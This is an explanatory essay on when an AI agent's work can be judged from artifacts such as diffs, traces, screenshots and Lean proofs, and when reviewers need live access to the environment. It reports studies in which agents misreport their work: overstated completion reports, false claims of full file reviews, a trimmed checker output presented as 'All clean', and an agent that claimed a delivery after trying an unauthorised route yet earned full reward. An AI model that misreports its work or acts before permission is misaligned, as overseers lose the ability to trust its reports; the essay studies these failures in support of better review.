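# Which AI agent tasks can be judged from files and which need access to the running environment

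## What an agent leaves for a reviewer to inspect

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or an office application. When it stops, a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, has to decide whether the work is acceptable. The reviewer can read what the agent hands over (a code change, a document, a log) or can inspect and operate the system on which the agent worked. Reading usually takes less effort and can be done anywhere, at any time. But some faults exist only in the running system, and for some tasks those faults are the most important ones to find.

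The choice mattered less when people watched the work. Early coding assistants proposed a line or a function, and the programmer read it before accepting it. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work out of sight, sometimes on a provider's remote machines. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to a report instead of following each action. Agents also rely on these reports when a job spans several sessions, because each session resumes from the records earlier ones left, so a false statement missed in the first review may never be checked again.

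### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools and some facts about the machine. The model can respond by requesting a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of requesting another tool call.

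The agent loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not anyone has confirmed that the task is done. Bolin points out that the main product is usually the code the agent wrote or edited, rather than its closing message. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so on long tasks the agent may write its closing message without the full record of its early steps.

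In an invented example, a housing charity asks an agent to add a "save draft" button to its online application for help with rent, so that applicants can stop halfway and finish another day. The agent reads the form's code, adds the button, writes a function that sends the half-filled form to the server, and runs the tests. One test fails, so the agent fixes the code and runs the tests again. The agent's environment is everything it can read or change during the task, which here means the code, the server program, the database and the browser it tests in. The environment state is the condition of all this at one moment, including things no screen shows, such as whether the database holds a saved draft.

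The charity would not want an agent experimenting on real applications, so it gives the agent a sandbox, an isolated computer or container with a copy of the website and some made-up applicants. The agent can work there without touching the charity's own systems. However, a sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox applies to the command-line tool that comes with the product, while tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

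When the agent stops, it leaves a final message and a set of changed files. Reviewers usually read the changes as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Here, one added line would create a button with the label "Save draft". On many software teams, the diff arrives in a pull request, a proposed change that awaits review before it joins the main code. Its title might be "Add save-draft button to rent form". The harness may also keep a trace, which records the agent's actions and what it observed after each one ("ran the tests: 41 passed, 1 failed"). Some products add screenshots or a video.

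All of these are artifacts, fixed objects that a reviewer can inspect without running the system that produced them. The environment itself can keep changing after the agent stops, or disappear when the provider shuts the sandbox down. A reviewer can still inspect it later from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's state that can be restored more than once. The charity's reviewer could press the button, restore the snapshot and try something else from the same starting point. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for verifying the work of agents that operate computers, saved a snapshot at the end of each task on an emulated Android phone, and restoring it took about fifteen seconds. Live access is the reviewer's ability to query or operate the environment, not only to read records of it, for example by typing into the form or asking the database for the newest draft.

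Even with live access, a reviewer needs a test oracle, which is a way of knowing which behaviour is correct. For the charity, this might be a line in the request ("drafts last thirty days") or a caseworker's knowledge of what applicants need. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to running web applications with planted faults, but no statement of what each application should do. One agent entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter and got CDXX, which is 420. It had no working idea of the right answer, and noted that the converter worked normally.

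### Six views of one button

Suppose the agent's final message reads, "I added a save draft button to the application form. All tests pass." The reviewer can learn from this how the agent understood the task and where to look first, but not that the site has a separate form for phones, which the agent never found. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user wanted a drop-down list for choosing domains. The agent changed one form and its server code, the software built without errors, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But separate controls on the same page for adding and editing entries still had plain text boxes.

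The diff is more exact. It shows which lines changed, whether the saving function exists and whether the agent deleted something unrelated. It does not show the state of the machine the code will run on. If the new code writes to a "drafts" table and nobody has created that table in the charity's database, every attempt to save will fail, even if every line of the diff is right. Code can also look right and do nothing. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent tried to fix a missing-table error by adding calls to create the tables, but the routine behind those calls discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. A patient reader of the code might have noticed this. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors.

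A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. Here it might call the saving function with a sample form and check for a reply of "success". If it passes, the function works for that input under those conditions. The test calls the function directly, so it would still pass if the button were not connected to the function. If it uses a stand-in for the server, it would also miss a fault in the real one. Something similar happened to a user in the same study. The user's agent tested a plug-in against a mock client (a simplified substitute for the real program) in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it hung on the next try. In *Agentic manual testing*, a guide for programmers who work with agents, Willison treats it as common for the server to crash on startup, or the page to lack a crucial element,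 after all the tests have passed.

A screenshot can show that a button is there, that its label is legible and that nothing overlaps it, but not whether pressing it does anything.

A screen recording shows the agent's actions and how the interface responds. For example, a reviewer might watch the agent fill in two fields and press a button, after which the notice "Draft saved" appears. The recording may not reveal that the page displays this notice on every press, whether or not the server has stored anything. If the video ends there, the reviewer has seen only the interface respond. The recording also covers only the steps the agent took, so the reviewer can't use it to find out what happens with an empty form.

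With live access, the reviewer can type a few words, press the button and reload the page. If the words are gone, the server never stored them. Wang and colleagues use the term "far" defects for faults like this, which look fine on the screen where the user triggers them and surface only somewhere else. If the words come back, the evidence is much better than anything above, but the page may have kept the draft only in the browser's own storage. The draft would then return for the reviewer, who is using the same computer, but an applicant who started on a library computer and continued on a phone would find an empty form. The reviewer could detect this in seconds by querying the database.

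*LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which checking that a record survived a reload failed to reveal that one of its values was wrong. A user asked an application to set the priority of a record about a wetland sensor to medium. The interface acknowledged the update and displayed "Normal". The record was still there after a refresh and after the user closed and reopened the application, so it passed the persistence check. But independent reads of the stored record showed a priority of low each time.

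### Requirements on the result and on the method

A database query can show whether the draft exists, but not how the agent produced it, which sometimes matters to the user too. An outcome requirement applies to the final result, for example that drafts must survive a reload. A process requirement applies to how the agent reaches that result, such as an instruction not to open real applicants' records while testing. Reading those records wouldn't change the finished button, so inspecting the button can't show whether the agent obeyed.

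Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's example test for a customer-service agent checks both the outcome and the trace. It queries the final state to confirm that the support ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and searches the trace to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. An agent that refunded the right customer without verifying their identity would pass the outcome check but fail the trace check.

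Checking only the outcome can also reward the wrong behaviour. *EnvOpt* (2026), a work on environments for training agents, describes a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. In two runs, the agent tried a route before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. The agent acknowledged the error in one run but claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips. In both runs it later obtained permission and completed the delivery, and both earned full reward because the automatic checker tested only the final state.

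Some process requirements are almost impossible to check from the finished product. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, including vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and auditing the code of a billing service. They then searched the traces for evidence that the agent had opened every file, using a lenient standard that counted a file as touched if one line unique to it appeared. Agents still left files untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. A reader would have had a hard time telling this from the finished review, even though agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

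The trace can show that the agent sent the command to save a file, but the file may still not contain the new text.

### The agent's account and grounded evidence

An agent's final message, pull request description and any summaries are its own account of the work. Grounded evidence comes from a check the reviewer's side runs, such as a reload or a database query. Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction in their verifier, which treats an agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence. The verifier can use this evidence to decide where to look, but never as the sole basis for marking a requirement as met. A file read or a fresh database query counts as "attested" evidence.

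Yang and colleagues checked 435 agent reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They did not count a claim as unsupported merely because there was no test for it. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to logging, so the rate inside companies may differ. Agents seem to overstate their work more often than they invent things outright. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. Users also describe plain falsehoods. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of the failures users post about, found that 10.3% of user complaints concerned actions that the agent had misrepresented, and 3.2% concerned misrepresentations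 of the state of its environment. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misrepresent their work in general.

An agent's account is still worth reading, especially where it admits a shortfall. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, compared final reports on building and improving agents with the record of each run. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. These numbers are small, but the pattern is what one would expect. It suggests that a reviewer short of time can mostly accept an agent's admission that something didn't work and concentrate on checking claims of completion.

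A trace falls between an account and grounded evidence. The harness records the tool output, so the agent can't simply make it up, but the agent chooses which commands to run and how much of the output to keep. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only one line of its output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line was real and showed that the check had run, but a later run found a formatting error. Willison's tool Showboat helps a little by running each command itself and pasting the actual output into a document. This discourages an agent from writing down results it didn't get, though the agent still chooses the commands.

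A reviewer who relies on the wrong evidence can approve work that fails its requirements (false acceptance), as when the charity publishes a button that loses drafts. The reviewer can also reject work that meets them (false rejection), as when a test fails a working button because its label reads "Save draft" and the test checks for "Save as draft". In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a false claim after the user challenged it took 4.3 more user messages on average and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The charity's mistake would do more harm, because applicants would discover it when they came back to finish their forms.

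## When a file is enough to judge the work

If the charity's reviewer has only a screenshot of the notice "Draft saved", one way to decide whether to ask for more is to imagine every agent run that could have left that screenshot. An artifact settles a requirement only if all the runs that could have left it meet the requirement or all of them fail it. If some meet it and others fail, a more careful reviewer or a more capable model can't tell which happened either, because the artifact is the same in both cases.

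The screenshot is enough to check that the notice reads "Draft saved", but not that the server stored the draft, since the page may display the notice either way. Whether a file is enough therefore depends on the requirement, and most requests contain several. It also depends on what the reviewer already knows. If the reviewer has confirmed that the page displays the notice only after the database reports a successful write, the screenshot becomes good evidence that the server stored the draft.

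### The lowest error a reviewer can reach

Many artifacts are informative without being conclusive. Write A for the artifact, R for the event that the run meets the requirement, and P(R|A) for the probability of R among runs that leave that artifact. A reviewer who accepts is wrong with probability 1 − P(R|A), and one who rejects is wrong with probability P(R|A). The best possible reviewer picks whichever is smaller for each artifact. Averaged over all runs, this reviewer still errs at the rate

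E[min(P(R|A), 1 − P(R|A))]

where E stands for the average. Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) credits the formula to a 1968 paper by Cover. It is zero when every artifact that can occur settles the requirement.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 runs end on a screen that displays "saved", and the server stored the draft in 720 of those (90%). A reviewer who sees only that screen makes 80 mistakes by accepting all 800 runs and 720 by rejecting them all, so the lowest possible error rate on these runs is 10%. The other 200 runs end on an error message and stored nothing, so the reviewer can reject them all without error. The lowest possible error rate over all 1,000 runs is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0%, or 8%. If the reviewer reads the stored file instead, P(R|A) is always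 1 or 0, and the lowest possible error rate falls to zero.

The formula gives false acceptance and false rejection equal weight, but the charity might not. If publishing a broken button is more than nine times as bad for the charity as sending back a working one, its best policy is to reject every run that ends on the "saved" screen, including the 720 good ones. The result also depends on the agent, so a reviewer who has done well with screenshots from one agent can't assume the same of the next. If an agent really stores the draft in 99% of the runs that end on that screen, the minimum error there falls to 1%, although the screen is no more informative.

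Sun and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on an emulated Android phone. A model that judged each run in a single pass, from the observations it was given, accepted 15.4% of the failed runs. Their own verifier, which could also read files and databases, accepted 7.7%. Some of that difference probably has other causes, because the verifier also made more checks and abstained on 18% of runs, and the study counted abstentions as rejections.

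### Missing information and excessive cost

Reviewers also make mistakes when they have all the information they need. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) describes an agent asked to make Django, a framework for building websites, refuse any value other than true or false in one kind of database lookup. The agent added a guard that rejected values not in the pair (True, False), and wrote a test for it. The guard looks right but still lets the number 1 through, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. A reviewer can discover this from the diff and the rules of Python, so one who approves the change has failed to work out what the guard does.

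If information is missing, the reviewer needs another artifact or live access. If the information is present but hard to extract, more time or a better tool may be enough, and often the best tool is to run the code. Source code, inputs and environment together may determine everything a program will do, but following its steps by hand could take years, while a computer can run them in a second. Running the code then reveals nothing that the reviewer couldn't in principle work out from the files, but it can make a large practical difference. For example, five of the six smaller or older models that Guo and colleagues tried as reviewers made better decisions once they had official test results.

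Rice's theorem puts a limit on automatic analysis that extra time doesn't remove. It concerns what a program computes, not how its text is written. For any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, meaning one that some programs have and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved this for the sets of numbers that programs can generate.

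No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it doubles its input. Suppose one could. Take any program p and any input i, and write a new program that first runs p on i, ignores the result, and then returns double its own input. The new program doubles its input if p stops on i, and never returns anything if p runs forever. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which Turing had already proved no algorithm can do.

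The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. A reviewer can still prove that a particular program is correct, and Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Programmers can also write in a restricted form that makes checking easier, or use a tool that sometimes returns "don't know". People usually run code because it takes less effort than analyzing it. The theorem gives no reason to prefer live access over files, because someone who runs a program can try only finitely many inputs, and a program that has produced no output for an hour may still produce some a minute later.

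### Four conditions

In practice, a reviewer can rely on a file when four conditions hold:

1. The artifact records every relevant change.
2. The reviewer knows the environment in which the work will run.
3. People or tools can judge the property in that form.
4. Nothing takes effect before approval.

Each of these fails in some ordinary tasks. Suppose the charity's agent runs out of disk space during testing and deletes a folder of old backups outside the code repository. The diff covers only the repository, so it would be the same if the agent had left the backups alone. The reviewer would have to check the trace or the machine to discover the deletion.

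A reviewer can often find what an agent left out by reading files, but they need the surrounding code and the original request as well as the diff, because even a complete diff shows only what the agent changed. Guo and colleagues examined 154 runs of one coding agent and found 101 defective results. In 76 of them, the agent had left out a needed branch, implementation or check.

A file can also behave differently in different environments. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on 26 files that the website had published in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Under the newest release of Lean, two of the files no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others listed an axiom that the site's pages didn't mention. The extra axiom didn't change what the theorems meant. But if a reviewer had approved the two broken files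 because they compiled under an earlier release, that approval would not have held for the new one.

Some properties are hard to judge from source code even when nothing is missing. For example, the charity may want its form to respond within two seconds when 500 people apply on the last day of a rent scheme. The code, the server's specification and the pattern of visits might together determine the response time, but engineers would normally measure it by sending simulated traffic to a copy of the site.

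Approval can also come too late to prevent harm. If the agent tests a reminder email by sending it to the charity's real mailing list, the reviewer may see this in the trace at once and reject the code, but can't recall the messages.

Checking a file can itself cause damage. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting claims about machine-checked proofs, describes how Anthropic asked the author to look at 13 million lines of Lean that the company had generated. The author put the code in a sandbox before trying to compile it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine.

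### Proofs that nobody has to read

A machine-checked proof, unlike the screenshot, can be judged from the file alone. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

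They could do this because a program called the kernel does most of the checking. It applies fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and this check doesn't depend on why the step is useful. People have to check only that the theorem's statement, with the definitions it uses, means what it should. For the Riemann hypothesis this took little work, because the statement is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.

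The communities then had to rule out other ways the proof could be wrong. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted its steps. The checkers worked on an inert export, so any malicious code hidden in the source files could not run during these checks.

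Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks on the original 175,187 files. One confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without a check like this, an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. A second kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements, and it passed six kernels. Although the two versions differ in length by a factor of more than 200, either is enough for a reviewer to judge whether the hypothesis is true. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the agent found the proof or how many attempts failed first.

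The most likely mistake is to misread what the file proves. The Xena Project guide gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the original theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. The Lean version looks correct, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero makes it false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

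When a result comes with Lean code, the main risk for a reviewer is that the code proves a true statement weaker than the advertised one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Lean code accompanied 290 results, and in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

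Checking a theorem's statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an algebra theorem whose proof is famously long. The statement depends on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. According to the Xena Project guide, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

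A Lean proof may also fail to support the written argument published beside it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but someone who needs to know whether the written argument is sound has to check it separately.

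The checker can have faults too. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. An independent checker that was a week out of date also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving a report of the fault.

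Lean now comes with checkers that have machine-checked proofs of their own consistency. One of them, con-leche, can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner, who created con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people worried that agents might exploit a kernel bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless someone told it to.

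### Certificates for ordinary programs

Long before AI agents, computer scientists worked out how to accept work from a source they don't trust. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, a method meant to let an operating system run strangers' programs at full speed. The system first publishes a safety policy, which might forbid programs from reading memory that doesn't belong to them. The supplier then attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.

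In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula describes how the supplier and recipient of a program agree on what must be proved. Each applies the same procedure to the program to derive a logical formula, the verification condition. If this formula can be proved, the program obeys the safety policy. The supplier has the harder job of finding a proof. The recipient only has to check that the attached proof proves the formula it derived itself, and can then run the program as often as it likes without further safety checks. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe.

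The proof guarantees only what the policy requires. Necula's worked example is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the function to follow the rules for data in memory and to return an integer, but not the correct sum, so a function that always returned zero would pass. Similarly, an agent could attach a valid safety proof to the charity's button even if the button lost drafts.

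*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with each output, a witness, which is evidence that this particular output is correct. The user supplies an input x, receives an output y and a witness w, and checks the three together.

Suppose the charity asks an agent whether it can split its volunteers into two shifts so that no two people who clash work together. If the answer is yes, the witness is a rota, which a reviewer can check against the list of clashes. If the answer is no, the witness is a ring with an odd number of volunteers, say five, each of whom clashes with the next. The shifts would have to alternate around the ring, but with an odd number, two neighbours must end up on the same shift. Mehlhorn uses the same two witnesses in *Certifying Algorithms* for the equivalent problem of colouring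 a network with two colours.

Checking an answer against its witness can reveal errors that ordinary use does not. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, had a program for testing whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* reports that this program had an error that nobody found until after years of intensive use. With a certifying algorithm, the user needs to understand only the checker and why the witness proves the answer, so the program's author could even keep the code secret.

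Finding proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines that the Xena Project guide's author had to sandbox, took 11 days to generate. Checking it still required a large machine, because the author's own computer ran out of memory and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

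If agents can produce proofs this quickly, the harder part for ordinary software may be stating what to prove. "Applicants can start on one device and finish on another" is clear enough to a caseworker, but a formal version would need exact descriptions of the browser, the server and the database. When a code change has no formal specification, Guo and colleagues still check the evidence instead of trusting the producer. The reviewer's side generates a test from the request and keeps it only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the agent's version, though a pass is much weaker evidence than a proof.

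## Code changes: reading the diff and running the tests

Few code changes come with a proof of correctness. A reviewer usually has limited time and must decide from the diff and some tests whether to merge the change.

Suppose the charity's site already had a function that stored finished applications, and the agent extended it to store drafts as well. The diff might contain these lines:

```
-def save(form):
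-    database.store(form, status="submitted")
+def save(form, is_draft):
+    if is_draft:
+        status = "draft"
+    database.store(form, status=status)
```

The agent removed the lines marked with a minus sign and added those marked with a plus sign. A reviewer reads the new lines and follows each case through them. If the applicant is saving a draft, the status is "draft". If the applicant is submitting a finished form, the status never gets a value, and the program crashes at the last line. The agent's test may well have passed because it only saved a draft and checked that it was in the database. A reviewer can find the fault without running anything, because every relevant line is visible.

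The same change causes a second fault. The function now requires two inputs, but the site's separate form for phones supplies only one, so nobody can submit an application from a phone any more. The diff doesn't show this because the agent never edited the phone form. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to search the rest of the code for calls to the function, or run a tool that does this.

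Some faults are hard to find even when all the code is available. If an applicant presses the button twice quickly, the server may handle both requests at once, and the request that finishes last determines which version of the draft is kept. The code permits either order, but a reader has to think of this possibility to check for it. Appearance is also hard to judge because a button's position and colour depend on style rules in several files and on the width of the screen, and few people can picture the result from text.

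Reading the code works better than running it for finding faults that don't affect the program yet. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, would merge an agent's work. The task was to write a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, but sent the remaining lines straight to the channel where the function currently prints. The output was correct, so no test of it would have revealed the fault. But if someone later changes where the function prints, the first line of the warning will go to one place and the rest to another. Under the maintainer's criteria, this was a reason to refuse the change.

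### Edits that the task did not need

A reviewer also looks for changes that nobody asked for. Agents have a reputation for making many of them, mostly because their diffs are long. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested this reputation in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, using 7,660 changes by 18 models. Every change had passed the tests for its task. They undid one block of changed lines at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

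Most of the changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer who originally fixed the problem, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. For code alone, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developer. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's change were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. A stricter check that also compared behaviour with the developer's fix reversed that order, so it isn't clear whether agents or developers leave more unneeded code.

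The unneeded blocks still deserve attention, because 89% of those that Goel and colleagues probed changed what the program did. Some raised or suppressed an error on inputs close to those in the task. The tests passed with or without these blocks, so a reviewer who relied on the tests would miss them. A reviewer who reads the diff can see each block as a few extra lines and question it.

Automatically removing unneeded code only partly works. When Goel and colleagues removed every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests, they found 67% of the unneeded code. But more than half of what they removed was actually needed, and 11% of the trimmed changes no longer solved the task. When asked to audit its own diff, the agent made fewer wrong removals but found only 36% of the unneeded code.

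A reviewer would have far more code blocks to question in larger jobs. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the changes contained about six times as many blocks as those on SWE-bench Verified. About 20% of an agent's blocks were unneeded, compared with 21% of developers' blocks.

### Reading and testing in controlled experiments

Researchers compared reading code with testing it decades before agents wrote code. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 74 people to look for faults in four small programs. Forty-two were advanced students at the University of Maryland, and 32 were professional programmers at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of functions for handling lists, and a program that maintained a database of references. Together they contained 34 faults, most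 made by the original programmers and the rest planted. The study appeared in a journal in 1987 and became the usual starting point for later comparisons.

Each participant used three methods on three different programs. For code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. For functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program, and checked its behaviour against the specification. For structural testing, they looked at the code and chose inputs until every statement had run at least once.

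The professionals found more faults, and found them faster, by reading the code than by functional or structural testing. Functional testing came second. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other group the three methods did not differ.

Reading and testing found somewhat different faults. Reading found more interface faults, which are mistakes in how one part of a program deals with another. Functional testing found more control faults, which send the program down the wrong path. These results come from only 34 faults, so the exact categories may not carry over to other programs, but the split makes sense. Someone reading both sides of a call can see that they don't match, while someone following branches by hand can easily lose track of which one the program will take.

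Readers were also the best at estimating what share of the faults they had found, and functional testers were the worst. Reviewers can use this estimate to decide whether to stop. After twenty successful runs, a tester knows that twenty inputs work, but may have little idea how much of the program those runs covered.

The programs in the experiment had no comments, which made them harder to read. But they were small enough for one person to understand completely, which may not be true of an agent's change to a large code base.

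Other experiments did not consistently favor one technique. Lott and Rombach's *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (1996) surveyed four comparisons of reading and testing, including Basili and Selby's and a later one at the University of Kaiserslautern. The Kaiserslautern students did about as well by reading as by running the programs, but functional testing took them the least time. Lott and Rombach argued that researchers should repeat such experiments to learn which conditions change the result, and should not consider a repetition a failure because its result differs. They also warned that programmers under pressure will give up careful reading unless they are convinced it works. That pressure is probably greater now that an agent can produce a change faster than anyone can read it.

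### What maintainers refuse after the tests pass

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which four active maintainers reviewed code written by AI agents. The maintainers came from three projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They read 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The benchmark's automated tests had already been passed by 265 of the pull requests. The maintainers accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

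Maintainers may disagree with their colleagues' merge decisions or their own earlier ones, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR treated this as the best score an agent could expect and scaled the results to match, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On this scale, the maintainers' merge rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

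Maintainers refused some changes over style or a project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The tests had missed these last two kinds of fault, which affect what the program does. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which a valid fix had failed.

Each agent in the study had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The study therefore doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

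The reviews also differed from normal ones. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change, and knew only that the changes had passed some tests. They may have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects. The changes were also small, and the human versions averaged about 17 lines.

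The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the merge rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The evidence on whether the gap was closing is also weak. Across all five models, maintainers' merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release.

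Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades agents against criteria that maintainers wrote for their own projects. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, but its benchmark covers models from many companies. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. They marked some criteria as blockers, and a change that fails any blocker scores zero. Other changes get a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

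Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are not merge rates, because an acceptable change can still lose points for style. The tasks are also much larger than those in the METR study. Still, the scores suggest that maintainers would object to something in much of the agents' work.

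One group of criteria in the new version concerns thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. An agent that fixes only the part named in the request can pass a test based on that request, and the diff will look fine unless the reviewer knows about the other part or looks for it. Reading the diff and running the tests are both poor ways to catch missing work, and weaker reviewers miss it especially often.

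### What a passing test shows

A test turns something a program does into a result that a reviewer can read later. The reviewer doesn't have to be there. But "passed" means only that the test's comparison with the expected result succeeded, and some tests compare almost nothing. Here are two for the charity's function, once the agent has fixed it:

```
def test_save_draft():
    save(sample_form, is_draft=True)

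def test_draft_keeps_rent():
    save(sample_form, is_draft=True)
    assert load_draft(sample_form.id).rent == 640
```

The two tests look the same in a list of results. The first only calls the function, so it fails if the function crashes but would pass if the function discarded the draft. The second loads the draft again and checks that the rent is still 640. This comparison, called an assertion, is the test's oracle.

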